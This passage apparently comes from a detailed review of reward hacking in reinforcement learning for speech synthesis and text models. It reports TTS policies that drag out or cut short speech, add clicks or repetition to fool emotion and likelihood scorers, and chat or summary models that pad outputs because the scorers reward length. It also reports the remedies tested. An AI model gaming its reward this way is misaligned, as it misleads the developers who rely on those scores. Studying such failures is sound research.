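The evidence on naturalness is weaker. Speaker similarity and automatic estimates of sound quality barely changed, but the study had no listening test. In *Sarashina2.2-TTS*, similar automatic estimates had rated every synthetic voice above the real recordings, so a good score does not rule out a loss of naturalness that listeners would notice.

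### What happened without the KL penalty

The researchers also ran both rewards with beta set to zero. The mean output length more than doubled within the first few thousand steps under the kana reward, but changed only moderately under the ordinary reward. With beta at 0.04, the chosen kana model's speech was on average 98.5% as long as the original model's, and the ordinary-reward model's was 97.1% as long.

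This is good evidence that the penalty mattered in this setup, since the compared runs differed only in beta. It does not establish how strong the penalty has to be, because the paper reports no values between 0 and 0.04. The paper also reports no repeated training runs. Its five random seeds vary how a finished model generates speech, so they don't show how often training would produce the same result.

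Zhu and colleagues call the lengthening "degeneration" but do not explain what caused it, describe how the long recordings sounded or give their error rates. That makes it hard to say whether this was specification gaming. It was if the long recordings earned a higher reward. But if the policy had lost the ability to stop, as the Korean model did in one of its runs, the extra sound may have lowered the reward.

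Any explanation is therefore conjecture. One possibility is that the kana reward favoured careful articulation. *Sarashina2.2-TTS* notes that the kana recogniser, unlike ordinary Whisper, cannot fill in a word from context. If a casual speaker slightly slurs *kare* ("he"), the kana recogniser may write *hare*, while Whisper would recover the right word. A slower voice that pronounces each sound fully would avoid such errors. In that case, the same limitation that helps the recogniser catch misreadings would also encourage slow speech. However, this account does not easily explain the size of the effect, because the benefit of slowing down should run out well before a sentence takes twice as long.

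Silence could account for a larger increase. If the kana recogniser outputs nothing for a pause or for quiet noise after the last word, the policy can delay its stop token without lowering its reward. Continued babbling is less likely to have escaped a penalty, because when another TTS system produced garbled speech in the *Sarashina2.2-TTS* tests, its kana CER rose even more than its ordinary CER. But silence alone does not explain why the two rewards behaved so differently, unless their recognisers treat it differently.

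The kana reward may also have changed the policy faster. Training with it reached the best checkpoint in less than a quarter as many steps as training with the other reward, so the same number of steps may have taken the policy further from the original model, with output length drifting as a result. The length bias in the original GRPO is a less plausible cause. GRPO averages its loss over the tokens of each output, which weakens the correction to each token of a long, bad output. Zhu and colleagues used the loss from Dr. GRPO, a variant designed to remove that bias, for both rewards.

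Measuring both the speaking rate without pauses and the length of the silence at the end of each recording would help separate these explanations. Existing work on other precise pronunciation rewards does not settle the matter. *SwanVoice* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) rewards correct sounds and tones in Chinese and English for much the same reason, but its model generates a stretch of speech as a whole, so it has no stop token to delay.

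### A reward for confidence that cut speech short

Length can also go the other way. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in LM-Based TTS Models via Distribution Alignment Using GFlowNets*, present a method called GOAT, which uses no recogniser during training. They had found that CosyVoice2 tended to make more errors when it was uncertain about its next token. Across 200 difficult sentences, the correlation between its average uncertainty and the logarithm of the CER was about 0.64. They therefore rewarded speech to which the model itself assigned a high probability:

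R = p^(1/T)

Here p is the probability of the whole token sequence, and T is a setting called the reward temperature. GOAT trains the policy to produce each sequence with a probability proportional to R, rather than to maximise R. When T is 1, the target is the model's existing distribution. Lowering T shifts the target towards sequences that were already probable.

The method cut the error rate on hard Chinese sentences from 13.72% to 6.61% with plain random sampling, and from 8.16% to 6.28% with CosyVoice2's usual sampling, which guards against repetition. But in some training runs the token sequences suddenly became much shorter and the audio stopped too early, which the researchers call reward hacking.

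The formula suggests a reason for the problem, though they do not derive the problem from it. A sequence's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so every additional token lowers it. If each token had a probability of 0.5, any particular 50-token sequence would be 2^50 times as probable as any particular 100-token one. At a temperature of 0.825, the ratio of their rewards would be about 2^60.6, so the short sequence's advantage would be some 1,600 times larger under the target than under the original model. The stop token is improbable in the middle of a sentence, which counteracts the advantage of ending early but may not always outweigh it.

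Liu, Fang and colleagues used two remedies. They gradually lowered the reward temperature from 1 to 0.825, and they raised the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, over the first 20 steps before reducing it along a smooth curve. With a fixed learning rate, output length collapsed before training had converged, and the best English WER shortly before the collapse was 2.64%, compared with 2.16% with both remedies. Output length also collapsed early when the peak learning rate was five times higher, when the decline was stretched over 3,500 steps instead of 1,500 or 2,500, or when the final temperature was below 0.825.

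There is less evidence that gradually lowering the temperature guards against collapse. When the researchers used a temperature of 0.825 from the start, training looked more stable, if anything, but the WER stayed near 2.7%. The decay seems to have helped accuracy, while the limits on the learning rate and the final temperature held back the collapse. These measures limit how much the formula's bias toward short sequences affects training, but they don't remove the bias.

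### Controlling length directly

Developers can instead put length into the reward, as Zhong, Yang and Wang (2025) did at the Chinese company Tencent in *Multi-Reward GRPO for Stable and Prosodic Single-Codebook TTS LLMs at Scale*. They use the length of the text and the speaking rate in the reference clip to estimate how long a recording should last. The recording earns 1 if its duration falls within a set tolerance of that estimate and 0 otherwise. For example, if the speaker in the clip talks at five syllables per second, a thirty-syllable sentence should take six seconds. With a tolerance of 20%, a figure chosen here for illustration, any duration from 4.8 to 7.2 seconds would earn 1.

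This reward compares length with a standard outside the policy's own outputs, unlike the median-duration reward that Gao and colleagues used. If a whole group of recordings slows by half, all of them fail. But they then all score zero, so the length reward no longer pushes the policy back towards a normal pace. When every recording passes, the policy can still drift towards the slow edge of the window.

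The length reward has a weight of 0.1, while the others have a weight of 1. Since the recognition reward is 1 minus the error rate, leaving the length window lowers the total reward as much as a ten-percentage-point increase in the error rate would. A model whose error rate is already below 3% can rarely gain that much by slowing down.

Zhong and colleagues added their rewards one after another to a Llasa model, the family that also supplied the base for the monotone Korean voice:

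| Rewards | Chinese CER (%) | English WER (%) | Chinese MOS | English MOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.59 | 2.97 | 3.68 | 3.57 |
| Recognition and speaker similarity | 1.31 | 2.66 | 3.77 | 3.69 |
| Length window added | 1.23 | 2.48 | 3.81 | 3.75 |
| Limit on token uncertainty added | 1.12 | 2.25 | 4.01 | 3.90 |
| Pause pattern added | 1.10 | 2.12 | 4.25 | 4.12 |

The length window improved every number, but it raised listeners' ratings by only 0.04 points in Chinese and 0.06 in English. In the paper's main listening test, ten people rated 100 recordings, and at that scale such small differences could be chance. The last reward, which checks whether the pauses match a pattern that a language model had judged natural for the sentence, raised the ratings by more than 0.2 points in both languages. Because the rewards were added in a fixed order, the table does not show what each would do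 alone. The paper also gives no durations, so it is unclear how much slowing or early stopping the window prevented.

A length target can also be too strict. *DuraS2ST* (2026), a paper on translated speech that must match the original's duration, warns that penalizing small deviations can make a model sacrifice accuracy and natural sound to hit the target, so its reward allows a margin. *Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS* (2026) combines a KL penalty with a reward term that discourages only unusually long or short outputs. It also leaves dialect and instruction-following examples out of the first phase of reinforcement learning, because the basic reward does not capture what matters in them.

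*DMOSpeech 2* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) trained only the choice of length with reinforcement learning. Its speech generator needs the total duration before it starts, and a separate network chooses this from 300 options, spaced a tenth of a second apart, up to 30 seconds. GRPO trained this network with 16 durations per sentence and a beta of 0.04, while the generator stayed fixed. The reward combined the recogniser's confidence in the correct text with speaker similarity. Training skipped any batch in which the rewards differed by less than 0.01, so the network did not learn from trivial differences.

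After 1,500 steps, the English WER had fallen from 3.750% to 1.752% and the Chinese CER from 2.000% to 1.527%. Listeners also rated the speech as more natural than speech timed by the earlier length predictor, which was trained only by imitation. The differences, 0.43 points in English and 0.26 in Chinese, were statistically significant. A recognition reward can therefore improve timing when the initial timing is poor and the policy controls nothing else. *DMOSpeech 2* does not report whether the chosen durations became longer or shorter. If they became longer, listeners evidently preferred the slower speech, at least up to where training stopped.

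## Emotional speech that satisfies a classifier with clicks and repetition

A recognition reward does not measure emotion, so developers who want an angry or cheerful voice need another score. They often use a classifier, a network trained on labelled recordings to output a probability for each emotion. If the prompt asks for anger, the reward is the probability the classifier assigns to "angry", or its logarithm.

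An emotion classifier's score constrains speech much less than a transcript does. A reading of a fifty-character sentence must get all fifty characters right for a perfect CER, but for a good emotion score it only has to make the classifier favour one label out of perhaps five. Many sounds that no listener would call angry may push the classifier towards "angry". A classifier trained only on recordings of people has also had no examples of odd synthetic noises that should score low.

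### Sending the gradient into the speech model

GRPO gives each reading a single score, which does not identify the sounds that earned it. Gao, Du and Zhang (2025) proposed a more detailed signal, DiffRO, in *Differentiable Reward Optimization for LLM based TTS system*. If the reward model is a neural network, its gradient specifies how much a small change in each input would raise or lower the reward. DiffRO carries this gradient back into the speech model and adjusts the model's parameters to raise the reward. *CosyVoice 2* (2024) had already used a differentiable reward from a speech recogniser, and DiffRO extended the idea to emotion, sound quality, age and gender.

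Sampling normally blocks the gradient. A slight change in a token's probability either leaves the same token in place or replaces it with a different one, with nothing in between. DiffRO gets around this with a technique called Gumbel-Softmax, which gives each possible token i a weight:

w_i = exp((log p_i + g_i) / τ) / Σ_j exp((log p_j + g_j) / τ)

Here p_i is the token's probability under the policy, g_i is random noise, and the temperature τ controls how sharply the weights favour one token. The noise distribution is chosen so that the token with the largest weight is a fair random draw from the policy. The reward model receives only that token, but training computes the gradient as though it had received the weighted mixture of all the tokens. The update therefore also reflects tokens that were not drawn.

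DiffRO is efficient partly because its reward model takes speech tokens as input, so training doesn't have to produce audio. When Gao and colleagues timed their own reinforcement learning system, which did produce audio, the decoder took longer than any other component. Unlike GRPO, DiffRO also doesn't need readings of the same sentence to differ, which helps because a TTS model's readings tend to sound very similar, as Gao, Du and Zhang point out. It can learn from a single reading, even one with a perfect transcript, as long as the recogniser could assign the correct text a higher probability.

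With a recognition reward, DiffRO cut CosyVoice2's error rate from 1.56% to 0.78% in Chinese and from 2.75% to 1.89% in English. With an emotion reward added, the share of readings that a classifier matched to the requested emotion rose by 8 to 24 percentage points, depending on the emotion and language. The largest gain was for sad Chinese speech, from 52% to 76%. However, the classifier, emotion2vec, had also labelled the emotions in the reward model's training data, so the test partly measured how well the policy had been trained to match emotion2vec's labels. The policy also learned to produce laughs, sobs and audible breaths, which suit emotional speech, although nobody had specified them.

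DiffRO is just as efficient at learning to exploit the reward model's mistakes. GRPO can reinforce an exploit only after it appears in one of the policy's samples, whereas DiffRO's gradient pushes the tokens towards whatever the reward model scores more highly, even if no sample has ever included it. For example, if a click slightly raises the probability of "angry", the gradient indicates which tokens to change to produce one.

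Direct gradients are not always unstable. In the comparison by Gao and colleagues, which used a recognition reward, DiffRO stayed stable after plain GRPO had begun to deteriorate. DiffRO also had lower error rates in Chinese and English, but slightly lower speaker similarity. The risk depends on how easily the policy can raise the score without improving the speech.

### Noisy tokens and clean audio

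An experiment on sound quality shows how much the reward score can change without a matching change in the audio. Gao, Du and Zhang trained CosyVoice2 towards chosen quality levels, including deliberately poor ones. They used the reward model to score the policy's tokens, a separate program called DNSMOS to score the finished audio, and then the reward model again to score tokens obtained by re-encoding that audio.

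| Target quality | Policy's tokens | Finished audio | Re-encoded audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.82 | 3.84 | 3.88 |
| 2 | 2.20 | 3.77 | 3.47 |
| 3 | 3.14 | 3.81 | 3.66 |
| 4 | 3.96 | 3.86 | 3.92 |

With a target of 2, the token score fell by 1.62 points, close to the drop the reward was designed to produce, while the audio score fell by only 0.07. Differences between the two scoring programs cannot explain the whole gap. The reward model itself gave the re-encoded audio a score of 3.47, so re-encoding had removed about three quarters of the drop.

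The noise disappeared in the decoder, which DiffRO leaves unchanged because it trains only the language model that chooses the tokens. The decoder consists of a flow-matching model, which gradually turns random noise into acoustic features that fit the tokens, and a vocoder, which turns those features into a waveform. Both learned from clean recordings and can remove noise, so they produce fairly clean sound even from tokens that indicate noisy speech. Gao, Du and Zhang had even more trouble controlling age and gender, because CosyVoice2 adds most information about the speaker during flow matching. *The Evolving Bottleneck in Speech Generation* (2026), a retrospective on the CosyVoice series, notes that DiffRO does not give the language model feedback from sound reconstruction.

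The gap was harmless in this case, since few people want a worse recording, but it also limits improvements. A target of 4 raised the token score by 0.14 and the audio score by only 0.02, so a developer who tracked only the training reward would have overestimated the gain. The decoder doesn't clean up everything, because it has to preserve what the tokens convey about words and delivery, and unwanted sounds can get through the same way.

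### Mouth clicks and harsh plosives

In *RRPO*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) used DiffRO to make speech more emotional. The policy learned to add unnatural mouth clicks and harsh plosives (consonants such as "p" and "t" that release a burst of air), which raised the emotion score but made pronunciation and naturalness worse. The paper does not explain why the clicks raised the score or for which emotions. One guess is that angry and surprised speakers pronounce consonants more forcefully, so the classifier learned to associate sudden bursts of energy with those labels.

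Wang and colleagues tried to fix the classifier rather than the policy. They trained it further on 10,000 recordings of one man speaking Mandarin, labelled by people as angry, happy, sad, surprised or fearful, and added three safeguards.

Label smoothing addresses overconfidence. An ordinary label gives the correct emotion a value of 1 and the others 0, so training keeps pushing the classifier towards certainty, although emotion in speech is often ambiguous. The smoothed label for emotion k is:

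y′_k = (1 − ε) × y_k + ε / K

With ε at 0.1 and five emotions (K), the smoothed labels assign 0.92 to the correct emotion and 0.02 to each of the others. The policy's reward is the negative of the classifier's training loss. If that loss uses the smoothed labels, as the paper's formula implies, the reward peaks when the classifier gives the requested emotion a probability of 92%. Exaggerating the speech to raise that probability from 92% to 99% would then lower the reward.

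Energy-adaptive mixing trains the classifier to change its output gradually as the sound changes, which should make it harder for a brief noise to swing the score. A program overlays part of one recording on another and mixes their labels according to the length and energy of the added part. If a snippet of sad speech gets a weight of 0.1 in a happy recording, the classifier's loss is 0.9 times the loss for "happy" plus 0.1 times the loss for "sad".

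Adversarial training is meant to make the classifier less sensitive to small distortions. For each example, the researchers calculate which small change to the classifier's internal representation of the speech would increase its loss most, then train the classifier to give the right label despite that change. This resembles the optimization the classifier will face, since DiffRO also follows the classifier's gradient to find high scores. But changes to the internal representation need not correspond to any sound that the policy could make.

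Twenty native Mandarin speakers then rated 50 sentences for emotional expression and naturalness on a scale from 1 to 5. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| System | Emotion | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|
| CosyVoice2 | 3.27 ± 0.09 | 3.65 ± 0.06 |
| Supervised training on the emotional recordings | 3.52 ± 0.06 | 3.72 ± 0.07 |
| DiffRO | 3.65 ± 0.11 | 3.61 ± 0.13 |
| RRPO (DiffRO with the repaired classifier) | 3.78 ± 0.08 | 3.81 ± 0.09 |

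DiffRO scored higher than supervised training on emotion and lower on naturalness, as one would expect if the policy had exploited the classifier. Wang and colleagues call its naturalness score "substantially lower", but the difference is 0.11 points and the intervals overlap (3.48 to 3.74 for DiffRO, 3.65 to 3.79 for supervised training). The overlap doesn't rule out a real difference, especially if the same people rated both systems, but these ratings alone don't establish one. The clicks are better evidence of gaming, although the paper doesn't count them.

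RRPO had the best average on both scales, but it is unclear how much each safeguard contributed. On one Mandarin test set, the classifier's accuracy rose from 64.4% to 72.8% with label smoothing and to 82.3% with mixing, then fell to 81.7% with adversarial training. The starting point appears to be DiffRO's original reward model, which had not been trained on the 10,000 new recordings, so the first gain may be due as much to better data as to smoothing. The test measured how well the classifier recognised emotion in ordinary recordings, not whether a click still raised the score.

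Another remedy is to train the reward model on the policy's own outputs. In *Imitation Learning for Elder-Facing Speech Synthesis*, the reward model that led to drawn-out speech scored two machine readings at 3.50 and 3.67, and an expert's recording of the same text at 2.67. The policy's readings contained an average of 11.5 seconds of silence, compared with 5.4 in the experts' recordings. The researchers repeatedly added the policy's outputs to the reward model's training data, ranked below the experts' speech and above neutral speech. After a second stage with more varied text, silence fell to 5.4 seconds and the average rating from eight older listeners was 3.78, compared with 2.70 without the reward model updates.

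### Emotion rewards with fewer restraints

In *HPRO*, Nie, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained CosyVoice2 with direct gradients from rewards for both emotion and content. When they removed the content rewards, the word error rate was 13.61%, compared with 4.02% for the full method. They attribute this to the same speech tokens carrying both words and emotion, so a change that intensifies the emotion can damage the words.

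Measured emotion also got worse. Emotional similarity fell from 0.641 before reward training to 0.584 after training without the content rewards, while the full method raised it to 0.672. But this measure is doubtful. *The False Resonance* (Tsai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such similarity scores could identify which of two recordings had the same emotion as a third. In one test, only the recording with the wrong emotion shared the third's wording. On one English collection, the large version of emotion2vec was right 50.1% of the time, no better than guessing, and the original version only 20.1%. Since wording affects the score so strongly, garbled words may have lowered it even if the emotion was intact.

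Sending the gradient through the decoder as well would remove the mismatch between tokens and audio, but the reward would still differ from what listeners want. Wang, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues (2026) did this in *NVAlign* to improve laughs, sighs and other non-verbal sounds. Their reward is the probability that a recogniser assigns to tags such as "laughs" given the finished audio. They also penalise the speech model for departing from its earlier behaviour during flow matching.

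Dropping that penalty raised the reward from 0.468 to 0.488. But the scores from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which judged the audio on a scale from 0 to 5, fell from 3.54 to 2.88 for accuracy and from 3.34 to 1.94 for perceptual effect. An automatic estimate of sound quality did not reflect this decline and rose slightly. Human listeners did not rate this version. When the method included the penalty and other safeguards, listeners found that it produced the requested sounds more often in all three systems on the main listening sets, and naturalness stayed within 0.1 points of its earlier level.

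In this experiment, direct gradients were also more effective than a form of GRPO. Training only the flow-matching component with direct gradients raised the reward from 0.397 to 0.441, while training the same component with GRPO left the reward at 0.392.

Even convincing laughter can conflict with a speech-recognition reward. In *GLM-TTS Technical Report* (2025), a laugh written as "ha ha" earns a reward of 1 if a detector finds laughter and the speech recogniser transcribes nothing for it. If the recogniser transcribes the syllables, the reward is 0, since the model has probably read them out as words. According to the report, weighting laughter more heavily made transcripts less accurate and the voice less similar to the target speaker's.

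### Repetition and silence under likelihood rewards

Emotion labels cannot capture everything about a performance, so some researchers reward style with a likelihood instead. *Evaluating and Rewarding LALMs for Expressive Role-Play TTS via Mean Continuation Log-Probability*, first released in January 2026, does this for scenes from Chinese television dramas. An audio language model receives the text of a line, the policy's reading of it and the text again. The reward depends on how well the model can then predict the actor's real recording:

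style score = (1/n) × Σ log P(r_k | text, policy's reading, text, r_1 … r_(k−1))

Here r_1 to r_n are the tokens of the actor's recording. If the policy's reading has a similar style, it should make the recording easier to predict. In a check with 32 expert listeners, when two readings' scores differed by more than 0.1, the higher-scoring one also had the higher rating over 80% of the time.

The researchers then trained the policy with GRPO, using the style score, a CER reward or both. Forty-eight annotators rated how well the resulting speech suited the character and scene, ignoring differences in timbre and audio quality.

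| Training | CER (%) | Style score | Listener rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 3.334 | −4.725 | 3.178 |
| Style reward only | 61.144 | −4.590 | 1.145 |
| CER reward only | 0.783 | −4.752 | 2.331 |
| Both rewards | 1.130 | −4.636 | 3.576 |

The policy trained only on style ended its utterances with fixed patterns of repeated sound. It had the best style score and the worst listener rating, far below its rating before reinforcement learning. These results are much clearer evidence of gaming than the small drop in naturalness under DiffRO. The KL coefficient was only 0.001, so the KL penalty did little to keep the policy near its starting point.

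The paper does not explain why repetition raised the score, but the formula allows it to. The audio language model already has the text, so the policy's reading need not contain intelligible words. The score is an average over the actor's tokens, so extra sound in the policy's reading does not directly lower it. The end of that reading also comes immediately before the recording the model has to predict, so it may influence the prediction more than earlier sounds do.

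Rewarding low CER alone produced the same flat delivery as other recognition rewards, and the rating fell from 3.178 to 2.331. The combined reward gives zero to any reading with a CER above 20% and otherwise subtracts an error penalty from the style score. Speech from the model trained on the combined reward was transcribed slightly less accurately than speech from the model trained on CER alone, but listeners rated it 1.2 points higher.

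A likelihood reward can also score the policy's own tokens. In *Edit Content, Preserve Acoustics*, Ren, Yi and colleagues (2026) use such a reward for software that replaces words in a recording. The reward is the average log-probability of the new speech tokens under a frozen TTS model, and they warn that it may favour silence or simple repetition. If ten speech tokens each have a probability of 0.2, their average log-probability is −1.61. Adding ten silent tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, raises the average to −0.86. This bias is the opposite of the one in GOAT, Liu and colleagues' method, which rewarded total probability and sometimes cut speech short. Ren and colleagues give zero reward to edits with a WER above 20% or a length that differs from the original's by more than 20%. They did not test the reward without these limits, so they have not shown that the padding occurs.

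Similar problems occur in related tasks. *Beyond Speech Captions* (2026) trains a policy to write instructions for how a TTS model should deliver a line, and the reward is the likelihood of a real recording given those instructions. The paper adds penalties for instructions that are too short, generic or repetitive.

Spoken dialogue models have also been rewarded for silence. *SteerDuplex* (2026) describes a model that listens while it talks and should stop when the user interrupts. A model that never speaks can be scored as if it had yielded, so the developers required speech before the interruption. In separate tests, rewarding only promptness left 25 of 96 outputs empty, and rewarding only audio quality left 41 empty. A combined reward left four empty.

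## Summaries, word lists and chat answers that grow because longer text scores higher

A speech policy could raise several of the rewards described so far by adding silence or repeated sound. Extra words similarly raise some text scores because each word may match part of a reference answer, and others because a reward model has learned to associate length with quality.

### Overlap with a reference summary

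An early case comes from automatic summarisation, where a standard score, ROUGE, measures how much a machine's summary overlaps with a person's summary of the same article. ROUGE-1 counts the single words that appear in both. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appears in both in the same order, with or without gaps. Each version gives a precision (the share of the machine's words that match) and a recall (the share of the person's words that the machine matched). The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two.

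*A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (Paulus, Xiong and Socher, 2017) compared three versions of a model trained to summarise news articles. The first learned only by imitating human summaries, the second followed imitation with reinforcement learning, using ROUGE-L as the reward, and the third combined the two objectives. For 100 articles, five people rated each version's summary on a scale from 1 to 10.

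| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The version trained on ROUGE alone had the best overlap scores and the worst ratings. Its summaries often ended in short, broken sentences. One about a Formula 1 race includes "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races. . The race. To lead 2,000 laps" and trails off in single words. That summary scored 50.00 on ROUGE-1, against 41.58 for the imitation model's summary of the same article.

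The F1 formula suggests why such fragments help. If the machine's summary has p words, the person's has r, and m words match, then:

F1 = 2m / (p + r)

An extra word adds 1 to p, but adds 1 to m only if it matches, so the expected score rises whenever the word's chance of matching is more than half the current F1. At an F1 of 0.39, a 20% chance is enough, and common words such as "in" and "the" may well reach it.

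Paulus and colleagues don't analyse the fragments this way or give the average length of the summaries. But they also tried a reward based on ROUGE-2, which counts matching pairs of adjacent words, and found that the resulting summaries almost always ran to the maximum length and often broke off abruptly. This fits the formula. With ROUGE-2 scores of only about 0.15 on these articles, an extra pair needed only about an 8% chance of matching to raise the score.

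The combined version minimised a weighted sum of two losses:

combined loss = γ × reinforcement loss + (1 − γ) × imitation loss

The weight γ was set to 0.9984 to compensate for the different magnitudes of the losses. This version kept about half of the gain in ROUGE-1 and two fifths of the gain in ROUGE-L. It also had the best ratings, though its lead over imitation alone was small. The imitation loss discourages fragments because people rarely write them. It works somewhat like a KL penalty, but it keeps the policy close to human summaries rather than to its own earlier behaviour.

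### Long lists of emotions

The same arithmetic applies when the answer is a list. In *AffectGPT-RL*, Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to watch a video clip and name the person's emotions, with no fixed set of labels. The reward has to treat "joyful" and "happy" as the same answer, so a program reduces each word to a base form, merges synonyms and assigns the result to a broader category on an emotion wheel, a diagram that groups specific emotions under basic ones. The program then removes duplicates, calculates F1 on the remaining categories and averages the result over five wheels.

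The trained model tended to produce long lists with many redundant words. Lian and colleagues explain that synonyms have no effect on the score, while each further word is another chance to match the reference. A wrong guess lowers precision, but often by too little to outweigh the chance of a match. If the reference contains three categories and the model has correctly named only one, its F1 is 0.5, and a further guess raises the expected score if it has more than a 25% chance of being right. A guess in a category the model has already named doesn't change the score.

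The researchers tried three penalties, each of which multiplies the reward when the model names more words (n) than the reference (m):

P1 = 1 / (n − m + 1)

P2 = m / n

P3 = log m / log n

These count words rather than categories, so they penalize added synonyms. The table shows the factors for a nine-word list against a three-word reference, along with the test scores.

| Penalty | Factor for 9 words against 3 | Score, single run | Score, mean of three runs |
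|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 68.39 | not reported |
| P1 | 0.14 | 67.60 | 67.74 |
| P2 | 0.33 | 67.79 | 68.05 |
| P3 | 0.50 | 68.05 | 68.00 |

All three penalties stopped the overlong lists and lowered scores by less than a point. The researchers prefer P2 and P3, because P1 also made the reward deteriorate. P3 is usually the mildest, but when the reference is a single word, log m is zero, so any longer list loses its entire reward.

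An earlier model trained on the same data without reinforcement learning scored 62.84, so most of the improvement remained after the penalties and did not depend on very long lists. However, the new model scored slightly below the earlier one on four tests of whether a speaker's sentiment is positive or negative. The researchers attribute this partly to the new model naming nuanced emotions where a simple label would do.

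*CoRe* (2026) describes a policy that rewrites queries for a video search service. Its reward depends on the relevance scores that the service's own model gives to videos users clicked on, compared with those they ignored. The policy learned to append clauses naming several things the user might have meant, because the model gave slightly higher scores when a query shared more words with the clicked videos. The program also cut off long queries before scoring them, so words beyond the limit did not affect the relevance score. The developers responded by multiplying the reward by one factor that shrinks as a query exceeds a target length and another that penalises hitting the limit.

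### How a preference for length enters a reward model

Most chat answers have no reference to match, so their score usually comes from a reward model. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, calls the exploitation of writing style, especially length, the most common form of reward hacking. The standard way of training a reward model assumes that the probability of someone preferring response A to response B depends on the difference between their scores:

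P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B)))

Training adjusts the model to make the recorded choices as likely as possible. Any feature that helps predict those choices can influence the model's scores, whether or not it was the reason for the choices.

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) studied this growth in length with three datasets. WebGPT contains 19,600 human comparisons of long answers to general questions. Stack contains 100,000 pairs of answers from technical question-and-answer sites, where the preferred answer has more upvotes. RLCD contains 40,000 pairs of chat replies that a language model wrote under contrasting instructions, such as to be helpful or unhelpful.

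The preferred response was the longer one in 55.7% of pairs in WebGPT, 59.6% in Stack and 63.1% in RLCD. Although these imbalances are modest, the resulting reward models' scores were closely tied to length. Among eight responses to the same prompt, the average correlation between length and score was 0.72 for WebGPT, 0.55 for Stack and 0.67 for RLCD.

The researchers tracked the reward model's confidence on each training pair to find out how a slight imbalance became a strong correlation. On most pairs, the model hardly learned to favour either response. It became confident mostly on pairs where the longer response had won, and most of its confident mistakes favoured the longer response. Length is equally easy to detect in every pair, whereas accuracy and helpfulness look different from one question to the next. If a model learns little else, length can explain most of the variation in its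 scores even though length predicts only 56% of the choices.

The imbalance can be much larger when the preferences don't come from people. One method treats a larger model's answers as preferred and a smaller model's as rejected. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) found that the preferred answer was longer in 81.66% of such pairs from two Qwen3 models, with a median difference of 510 characters. In a preference dataset for OLMo 2, an open language model, the figures were 55.25% and 64 characters.

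### A reward for length alone

Singhal and colleagues next used PPO to train a seven-billion-parameter language model on each reward model. Answers grew longer in all three settings, and the researchers estimated how much of the increase in reward came from length. They grouped answers into 20-token ranges and compared the rewards within each group before and after training. If training only shifts answers into longer groups that already score higher, the average reward rises even though no group improves.

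They also replaced the reward model with a formula that considers only length:

length reward = 1 − |length / L − 1|

The target length L was 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. As a further control, the researchers took eight answers from the original model and kept the longest. AI judges designed to simulate human preferences then compared each method's answers with the original model's.

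| Measurement | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length before PPO (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Mean length after PPO (tokens) | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain within length groups | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |
| Win rate, learned reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate, length reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate, length reward without KL penalty | 53% | 58% | 51% |
| Win rate, longest of eight | 48% | 57% | 52% |

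By this estimate, greater length accounts for about 98% of the reward gain on WebGPT, 47% on Stack and 73% on RLCD. The WebGPT figure is uncertain because few answers from before and after training had similar lengths. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer together, 15.1% of the gain came within groups of answers of similar length, so length still accounted for most of it.

The length reward reproduced nearly all of the improvement in win rate. The AI judges may favour long answers, but that cannot fully explain the result, because on WebGPT the policy trained on length won 56% of comparisons with answers averaging 118 tokens, while choosing the longest of eight answers won only 48% with an average of 141 tokens. The researchers suspect that the KL penalty discouraged crude padding such as repetition, so the policy learned to write more descriptive answers instead. The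 result is therefore stronger evidence against the reward models, which did little better than a formula that counts tokens, than against long answers.

Changes to PPO, including a stronger KL penalty, often reduced the lengthening but never eliminated it. When the researchers added a reward term that favoured short answers, training failed to improve the reward in two of the three settings. Balancing the preference data by length helped on Stack, where the policy's answers became shorter than the original model's and won 57% of comparisons with ordinary PPO. On WebGPT, balancing left the reward model barely better than chance, and on RLCD the correlation between length and score hardly changed.

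### The bias is not a straight line

The simplest correction subtracts a fixed amount from the reward for every token, on the assumption that each token inflates the score equally. Zhao, Cai and colleagues tested that assumption in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) by training a small network to predict a reward model's score from answer length alone. The predicted score rose almost linearly up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and in some cases dipped slightly. A fixed penalty that suits short answers would therefore be too harsh on long ones.

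They then trained the reward model to fit human choices while keeping its scores uncorrelated with the small network's predictions. They alternated between training the two networks, eight steps at a time, to keep the estimate of the bias up to date. The table gives the percentage of choices that each reward model predicted correctly.

| Reward model | All pairs | Longer answer preferred | Shorter answer preferred |
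|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 70.14 | 80.72 | 56.88 |
| Fixed penalty per token | 70.45 | 79.76 | 59.01 |
| Non-linear correction | 69.75 | 73.60 | 65.70 |

Most of the change doesn't show up in overall accuracy, because people had preferred the longer answer in 58% of the test pairs. The correction made a larger difference to the policies that Zhao and colleagues trained with DPO, using each reward model to choose the preferred answers in 8,000 pairs. The policy trained on the corrected model's choices wrote answers averaging 174 tokens, compared with 254 for the uncorrected model. The length-controlled win rate, which statistically adjusts an AI judge's verdicts for differences in length, rose from 58.6% to 62.2%.

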